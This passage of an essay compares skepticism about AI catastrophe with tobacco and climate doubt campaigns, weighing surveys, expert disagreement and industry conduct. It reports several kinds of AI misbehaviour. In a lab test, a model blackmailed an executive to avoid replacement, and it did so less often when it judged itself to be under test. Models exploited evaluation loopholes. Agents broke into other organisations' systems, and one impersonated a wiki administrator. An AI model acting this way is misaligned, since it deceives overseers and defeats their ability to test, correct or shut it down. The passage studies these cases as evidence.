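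Gary Marcus (2026) takes a similar position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the claim that AI may wipe out humanity within five years but says AI is already doing harm. He also defended Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had made the claim on television, against people spreading false stories about him.

### The same argument from different people

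Skeptics of AI catastrophe who have a financial stake mostly make the same arguments as those who don't, which suggests that money isn't the main reason for their doubt.

| Argument | Skeptics with a stake in an AI company | Skeptics with no documented stake |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate | LeCun, Andreessen | Pinker |
| Language models will not lead to superintelligence | LeCun | Newport, Bender |
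| Fear of extinction distracts from present harms | LeCun | Bender, Gebru |

Steven Pinker makes a version of the first argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he calls the scenario of AI subjugating humanity "dubious", while accepting that climate change and nuclear war are serious dangers. He thinks people confuse being intelligent with wanting things, a point LeCun and Zador also made a year later.

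Discrediting LeCun or Andreessen doesn't refute their arguments, since people without a financial stake make them too. That overlap doesn't make the arguments right, and it doesn't prove that the skeptics with a stake are sincere, because a paid advocate would sensibly pick arguments that honest people already find convincing.

Swoboda and colleagues give a good example of the third argument. In 2023 Gebru questioned how much attention worries about existential risk deserved. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Clegg was openly speaking for Meta, because presenting its position was his job. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper that criticised its technology. A reader could not tell from their statements alone which of them a technology company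 was paying.

Calling a skeptic an industry mouthpiece requires evidence about that person, like the evidence that eventually emerged about tobacco. Nobody has published such evidence about LeCun, Andreessen or Ng.

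## Evidence and expert disagreement about AI catastrophe

The first sign of manufactured doubt is that strong evidence of the harm already exists. For AI catastrophe, whether such evidence exists matters more than LeCun's shares or Ng's funds.

### What people could measure about smoking and warming

In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill wrote to Britain's doctors to ask about their smoking, and then followed the 40,000 or so who replied. Five years later they reported that the men's annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.47 for light smokers, 0.86 for moderate smokers and 1.66 for heavy smokers. This is a dose-response relationship, in which more exposure goes with more harm. Fisher's hidden trait could explain it away only if the trait was more common at each higher level of smoking.

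The evidence on warming began with physics. John Tyndall showed in a laboratory in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius, about twice today's best estimate. When the IPCC first reported in 1990, most of the feared warming was still in the future, so the case for acting rested partly on forecasts. But scientists could test the physics directly and compare the projections with thermometer readings, and even Exxon's own projections proved largely accurate.

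Nobody can calculate a death rate for AI catastrophe, because it has not happened. The argument that it might happen through loss of control has roughly four steps: AI systems become far more capable than they are now, some of them pursue goals that nobody intended, people fail to notice or correct this in time, and the result is a catastrophe rather than just an expensive accident.

A chain like this turns small disagreements about each link into large ones about the conclusion. Someone who gives each link a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets about 6 per cent for the whole chain. At 80 per cent a link the result is 41 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is less than 0.2 per cent. Someone at 80 per cent and someone at 20 per cent are both unsure about every link, yet their conclusions differ by a factor of more than 200. The calculation also leaves out other routes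 to disaster, such as an engineered virus, so it can understate the total risk.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report. The countries at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The experts had the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out.

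It found that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control, but warned that they were improving in the relevant areas. The evidence for the first step in the argument for catastrophic risk, that very capable AI is possible, has become much stronger. In a 2022 survey, the median estimate among AI researchers was that machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), by an academic AI researcher, said it was now very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues would confidently expect to stay out of AI's reach for long. This evidence counts against skeptics who doubt that such AI is possible, but it doesn't show whether it would be dangerous.

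There are two kinds of evidence for the second link, unintended goals, and one comes from laboratory tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies each handled email for a fictional business. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. In another, it also had to say whether it thought the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it said yes, and less than 7 per cent of the time when it said it was probably in a test.

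That difference matters for the third link, because developers rely on tests to notice problems. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, passing a safety test is weaker evidence that it is safe.

The other kind of evidence comes from real incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

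Skeptics have reasonable objections to the laboratory tests. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said it had seen no such blackmail in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares studies of "scheming" models with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used few controls and read human intentions into what the animals did, and the paper identifies the same habits in some AI studies. The institute is a government body that tests AI for dangers, so this criticism is hard to dismiss as industry doubt.

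The incidents are harder to attribute to an artificial set-up. But they killed nobody, and LeCun says the agents were only doing what people had asked. The incidents do show that a leading company failed to contain its own system, which supports part of the third link. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that an AI system could keep control while governments and engineers tried hard to shut it down, so the fourth link still depends almost entirely on argument.

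Wynder's experiment on mice was artificial too, since he painted tar on their backs, whereas smokers inhale smoke. It was persuasive because it agreed with earlier studies of lung cancer patients. There is no equivalent record of large-scale harm from AI to support the AI experiments.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

Without measurements of the danger itself, both sides appeal to what experts believe. The most quoted survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group has run the survey four times since 2016, and its *FAQ* uses the 2023 round to explain and defend the design. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a wider range of authors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their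 answers after seeing the group's.

| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Autumn 2023 | June and July 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Who answered | 2,778 authors from six leading journals and conferences, 15 per cent of those invited | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online, 4 per cent of those invited | 272 international experts |
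| What they estimated or described | The chance that AI causes extinction or something similar | The one thing about AI that worries them most | The chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks |
| Main result | A median of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording | 3 per cent named existential risk | Over 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 |

AI Impacts gave different versions of its question to randomly chosen groups. It asked one group how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent. Half of them answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. Many of the researchers were therefore much more worried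 than the median suggests. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, 68 per cent thought that very advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

A common criticism of the survey is that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5 per cent.

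Researchers who disliked the subject might have declined to take the survey. AI Impacts guessed from a small informal poll that this could explain around a tenth of the refusals, or 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. If all of these people would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5 per cent. This result depends on the guess of a tenth, though, and nobody can be sure of it because 85 per cent of those invited didn't answer.

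For comparison, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University had a median estimate of about 50 per cent before the talks began. Whatever its flaws, the AI Impacts sample was evidently not made up of people like that audience.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. But its own results show how much phrasing can matter. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation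 of every occupation, which is nearly the same event, 69 years later, in 2116. The extinction estimates varied much less, between 5 and 10 per cent across four wordings, though people with no practice in estimating rare events may write "5 per cent" when they only mean "unlikely". AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses and says they are mainly useful for correcting the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

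O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They instead let respondents write down any worry, then sorted the answers into about 50 topics. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. They conclude that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

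The 3 per cent who named existential risk don't contradict the 5 per cent median, because respondents to the two surveys answered different questions. A researcher can think AI has a one in twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 per cent also leaves out related answers that were counted under separate topics: "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent). Together with existential risk, these come to at most about 10 per cent, which is a small minority but as large as any single topic. AI Impacts in turn criticises the survey for its lower response rate and for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

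The Delphi study's results sound the most alarming of the three, but it counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. An expert could expect a cyberattack to cause such a loss within five years while still thinking extinction absurd.

### Whether industry researchers doubt more

If the merchants-of-doubt comparison applied to the whole field, industry researchers should doubt the danger more than university researchers do. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

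When AI Impacts compared groups of respondents in 2023, including people in industry and people in universities, every group's median estimate of the risk was at least 5 per cent. Company researchers as a group were therefore not dismissing the risk, although their median may have differed from that of university researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found something closer to what people who make the merchants-of-doubt comparison would expect, because researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But that statement covered every kind of risk, and about the same share of researchers in each sector thought that most people don't understand the potential risks.

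*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found the opposite pattern. In August and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth.

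Twenty-five people are too few to settle the question, and explosive growth is only one part of the case for catastrophe. But in July 2026, a much larger group took the same side publicly when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The companies employ many thousands of people, so the signatures don't prove that most of them agree. Still, nothing like it happened at the tobacco companies, where Rodgman and other scientists kept their conclusions within their companies.

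Company researchers might be more worried for several reasons. They see new models before anyone else does, people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to take a job building it, and belief in explosive growth suits a company that is raising money.

Academics have a reason for caution that doesn't involve money. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes an October 2026 meeting at which people from technology companies were more willing to speculate than academics were. It attributes the difference to the "AI winters", the slumps after failed predictions that Baum had also pointed to. Professors who learned in those years not to make grand predictions may now doubt predictions of catastrophe for the same reason they doubted optimistic ones.

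### How far this is from a consensus

Some advocates of strict controls say a consensus already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. Among its evidence, it cites the 38 per cent of researchers in the AI Impacts survey who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, though the other 62 per cent gave a lower number.

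The claim is more defensible than it looks from that figure, because a threat can be significant without being likely. Most people would not board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. If the surveys are roughly right, a large share of AI researchers think the danger is big enough to deserve attention. The field may broadly agree on that much, but it disagrees about how likely a catastrophe is, how it would happen and what governments should do about it.

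Experts on smoking and climate agreed about the causes of things that had already happened. In 1964 all ten members of the surgeon general's committee agreed that smoking caused lung cancer in men, though several of them smoked and the surgeon general had let the tobacco industry veto nominees. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers on climate, and 97 per cent of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to people. If climate scientists had been asked how likely warming was to end civilisation, their answers would probably have been as scattered as experts' answers are for AI.

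Individual estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe run from effectively zero to near certainty, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which quotes Yampolskiy's as 99.9 per cent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI has reportedly given a figure of 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. These people don't always define catastrophe the same way or consider the same period, but that explains only part of the gap.

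Even people who want limits on AI expect experts to disagree about the risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and how to deal with them, and predicts "no clear majority". It also predicts that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. They may already be converging on the narrower question of how fast to develop AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Some could favour this because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many fear extinction.

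### Whether to wait for proof

Casper and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the evidence is thin, and draw nearly opposite lessons from it.

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that demands proof before making any rules may never get it, because companies control much of the evidence and rules such as incident reporting requirements are needed to obtain it. They list 15 regulatory goals for producing such evidence and show that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to adopt more of them.

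OpenAI's mixed record of disclosure in 2026 partly supports them. Companies will evidently reveal some damaging facts voluntarily, but a government can't count on them to reveal every one.

A different objection is that the argument supports only rules that produce information, not bans on open models or caps on the size of new ones. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying such measures. Supporters of stronger measures must also argue that the first unmistakable evidence of a catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. The Hugging Face attack was arguably a small failure of this kind, and OpenAI's pause afterwards gives their view some support.

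In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a probability can rest on past cases, on a theory or on somebody's judgment. Car insurers can count millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using the record of earlier impacts and well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, which leaves only judgment. People can check a forecaster's election predictions against the results, but they can't do this for an event that has never happened, and a good record on elections may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict what people do based on probabilities that they can't justify to those who disagree.

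Estimating the risk of an event can still be possible when it has no precedent. In 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American engineers published estimates of how often nuclear reactors would melt down. No commercial reactor in the country had had a meltdown, so they worked from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the four links in the argument about AI, so the reactor example does more to show what data is missing than to answer Narayanan and Kapoor.

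A more direct reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that every policy, including doing nothing, is a bet on some view of the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability exists but calls expert estimates important inputs to policy. Though incomplete, this reply is correct, because a legislator who votes against a safety law because they consider extinction far-fetched has also relied on a probability.

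But it is hard to rely on an estimate when the experts' estimates are so far apart. Suppose an expensive ban would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save 40 million lives on average if the chance is 5 per cent, and 800 if the chance is one in a million. Nobody can show which estimate is closer to the truth, and the surveys can't settle it, because they measure what researchers believe, not how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

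The two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. An incident-reporting rule imposes so little burden that it is worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent or a small fraction of 1 per cent, and Narayanan and Kapoor support one. They disagree with many safety advocates mainly about more burdensome measures, such as restricting who may develop powerful models, which make sense only if the danger is fairly high. Critics who oppose those measures because the probabilities are shaky make a fair point about the evidence, but they need a further argument to oppose reporting rules, since those rules would improve the evidence.

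### Doubt without a consensus

A company can manufacture doubt before scientists reach a consensus. Judge Kessler dated the start of the tobacco companies' campaign to a decade before scientists agreed about smoking, and part of its purpose was to make the question look open for as long as possible. So disagreement among AI researchers doesn't by itself clear anyone of manufacturing doubt.

In 1954, the tobacco companies faced several studies of real patients that all reached similar conclusions. There is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophe as a whole, so the first mark of a merchants-of-doubt campaign is missing. Public uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe mostly matches what experts think. A campaign could still increase that uncertainty, but the increase would be hard to measure because there is no settled answer to compare it with.

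The first mark is present for some narrower claims. One is that the "black box" problem remains unsolved, which Andreessen Horowitz denied in 2023. Another is that AI agents have escaped their developers' control and broken into other organisations' computers, which is documented. It is also well established that many AI researchers think extinction is a real possibility. A skeptic who says AI will probably not wipe out humanity agrees with the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey, who gave that outcome a 5 per cent chance. But a company that paid people to say no serious researcher is worried would be manufacturing doubt as tobacco companies did, even if the catastrophe never came.

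## Companies that warn, and the accusation reversed

From 1954 onwards, cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful. Some AI companies instead warn that their own products could be dangerous. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

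Most of the technology industry did not join them. For *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the leaders of the most valuable technology companies had said about the danger. Of the people then running those companies, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos had called it "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement, but a few weeks later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. The warnings come mainly from companies whose whole business is building the most capable models, while companies that also sell advertising,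 phones or chips have mostly talked about AI the way any industry talks about its products.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon said researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

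The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also said the risk from current systems was low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

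On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. One was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

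Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed with him within a day or two.

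On 14 September, President Trump called such fears a hoax and suggested that the people calling for limits on AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). The same day, he called Huang, who was on stage, and told a hall full of technology investors and founders over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026)).

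In 1964 a government committee warned the public about smoking, and the tobacco companies disputed it. In September 2026 the warning about AI came from the heads of several AI companies, and the president disputed it with the support of the industry's main chip supplier.

### What companies know and keep quiet

Judge Kessler held the tobacco companies liable because their executives denied in public what they accepted in private. An AI company would fit that pattern if it had dismissed catastrophic risk in public while its leaders believed the risk was real.

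Hubinger, a senior scientist, posted under his own name that AI could kill everyone and that his employer had no plan to prevent it. This is at least as alarming as what Alan Rodgman told R.J. Reynolds in 1962, and if it had leaked from an internal file, it would look like the AI industry's version of the tobacco papers. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

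AI companies do withhold other information. OpenAI itself reported the Hugging Face attack, but it was slower to disclose that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. At least one agent posed as the site's administrator, using a username that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months. This is evidence of the company concealing an incident rather than denying a danger. Still, outsiders rely on such incidents to judge how well companies control their systems, so hiding one leaves the public too confident in that control.

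Companies have also discouraged former employees from talking. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. After reporters exposed such agreements that May, OpenAI said it would stop enforcing them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies held a great deal of information about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it. The letter is good evidence that the companies know more than they publish, but it doesn't show that they know things that contradict their public statements, in the way that Exxon's internal projections contradicted Lee Raymond's speech in Beijing.

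The internal documents that have become public mostly match the warnings. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a presentation that Page Hedley, a policy adviser, gave to OpenAI's executives around 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. In a 2015 email released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and the answer was almost certainly no. A few months earlier, Altman had publicly called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

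Mark Zuckerberg's conduct is closer to that of the tobacco companies. In *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg and Facebook researchers including Yann LeCun met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would "do the world harm", according to Metz. The cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel were also worried about public opinion. But nobody has shown that Zuckerberg privately believed Musk, and he dismissed the danger in public two years later, so he seems to have held the same view in private and in public.

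Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the reverse case. People who have spoken with him say he accepts that AI could replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". If they are right, he privately believes that an outcome other people consider dangerous is possible. He is not known for denying this publicly.

No published document shows an AI company publicly denying a catastrophic risk that it privately accepted. This is some evidence that no company has done so, since many former employees have spoken publicly and at least one large lawsuit could have exposed such a document. It isn't proof, because the tobacco companies' worst documents stayed secret for decades.

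Some leaders may say less than they believe. Lovely found that Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. Shortly before his brief removal in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think people were "all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay about AI's future did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind, or investors and lawyers may have influenced what he was willing to say. Leaving a danger out of an essay is a much milder fault than denying it, though it could also reassure people who should be worried.

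### Warning the public and opposing the rules

A company's warning doesn't commit it to supporting any particular law. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, and OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047 the next year. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill before giving its lukewarm approval.

In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) says technology leaders ask for regulation in public but lobby against it in private, which he calls a "feint". He reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These figures show that the industry has a lot of influence. They are weaker evidence of hypocrisy, because they don't separate lobbying against safety rules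 from lobbying about taxes or data centres, and because Meta has mostly not warned of catastrophe.

A company that opposes a bill may honestly believe in the danger and think the bill is badly written, or it may support regulation only as long as nobody proposes any. The best way to tell which is to look at how it behaves when legislators offer a specific text, especially one that would cost it money. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), makes this easier to do for Anthropic because it lists five elements he wants in legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

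Anthropic also kept preparing for a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei would say that a careful leading company can get its competitors to adopt better practices. This may be true, but the argument would also let Anthropic do what is profitable, so outsiders shouldn't accept it on Amodei's word.

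### Danger as advertising

Many people reverse the merchants-of-doubt comparison and accuse those who warn about AI of serving a financial interest. The simplest version of the accusation is that fear sells AI, because a model clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do useful work for a company. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for deliberate "fear marketing" a few weeks before the share sale. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon had anticipated the charge and denied that his own warning was a "marketing stunt".

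Part of this is plausible. Anthropic has always presented itself as the responsible AI company, and Amodei himself describes how this helps it recruit. When new employees have turned down other companies, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Anthropic's concern about danger may also attract cautious customers.

The actual warnings are harder to explain as advertising. Hubinger told potential customers and investors that his company did not know how to control what it was trying to build. Technology stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, because a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. The warnings have also not made Anthropic popular with the Trump administration, which temporarily banned one of its models.

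The history doesn't fit the accusation well either. Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic in 2023 and 2024, when their companies were raising enormous sums. Lovely notes that Amodei's 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits, published in October 2024, was partly an attempt to shed his reputation as a "doomer". He would have had little reason to do that if the reputation was attracting investors. The warnings became darker again in 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. The break-ins explain that timing at least as well as the share sale does.

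### Distraction from present harms

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In it, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. Cigarette companies asked for more evidence of a harm that was already occurring, and even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. AI executives, he writes, talk about a possible future harm so that politicians will neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes.

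His evidence is mainly about timing. US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act a few months later. He also points out that Musk signed a March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on the most powerful models but did not observe one. Musk incorporated an AI company that same month.

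Musk's conduct is a good reason to distrust him, but a weaker reason to distrust the companies that already led the field, because the Future of Life Institute organised the March letter and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. The AI Act also fits the accusation poorly. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept the rules on AI in hiring, policing and other sensitive areas, and added duties for developers of the most capable models. Fear of future systems seems to have increased regulation in that case. The usual public arguments for weakening AI rules have been about innovation and red tape, as Birhane and colleagues found, rather than extinction.

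Talk of extinction doesn't seem to make the public forget about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk worried more about it, but no less about bias, misinformation and jobs. The experiments measured opinion just after reading, so legislators, who have limited time, might still neglect one problem for another.

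Kayser-Bril thinks the companies' leaders probably noticed that the story worked and made use of it. He considers a conspiracy, with a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel, less likely. He is accusing them of amplifying a fear, which they could do even if they really felt it.

### Baptists, bootleggers and a slower race

The version of the accusation most popular with skeptics is regulatory capture, which LeCun put to Tegmark in 2023. A rule that costs every company about the same can help a large one. If a safety audit cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

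Amodei's proposal raises a different problem, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids companies to limit competition between them. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government help. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A safety agreement could look like a cartel from outside, because in both cases a few companies decide together to release better products more slowly.

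Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors that September, and it would be asking the government to impose practices it already follows. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks inside an AI company could stay independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees next to them, he writes, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and points out that supervisors inside banks have power because the law puts them there.

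These are strong objections to letting the industry regulate itself. However, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would restrict the leading company most, at least at first, though it could also protect that company's lead. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies more forcefully, while LeCun and Andreessen use the same suspicion of selfish motives to argue for fewer rules, so finding such a motive behind a proposal doesn't show which of these to choose.

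Andreessen's "Baptists" and "bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who described the general pattern in 1983 while working at the US Federal Trade Commission. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them because the legal shops were closed. The two groups didn't have to meet to support the same laws. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

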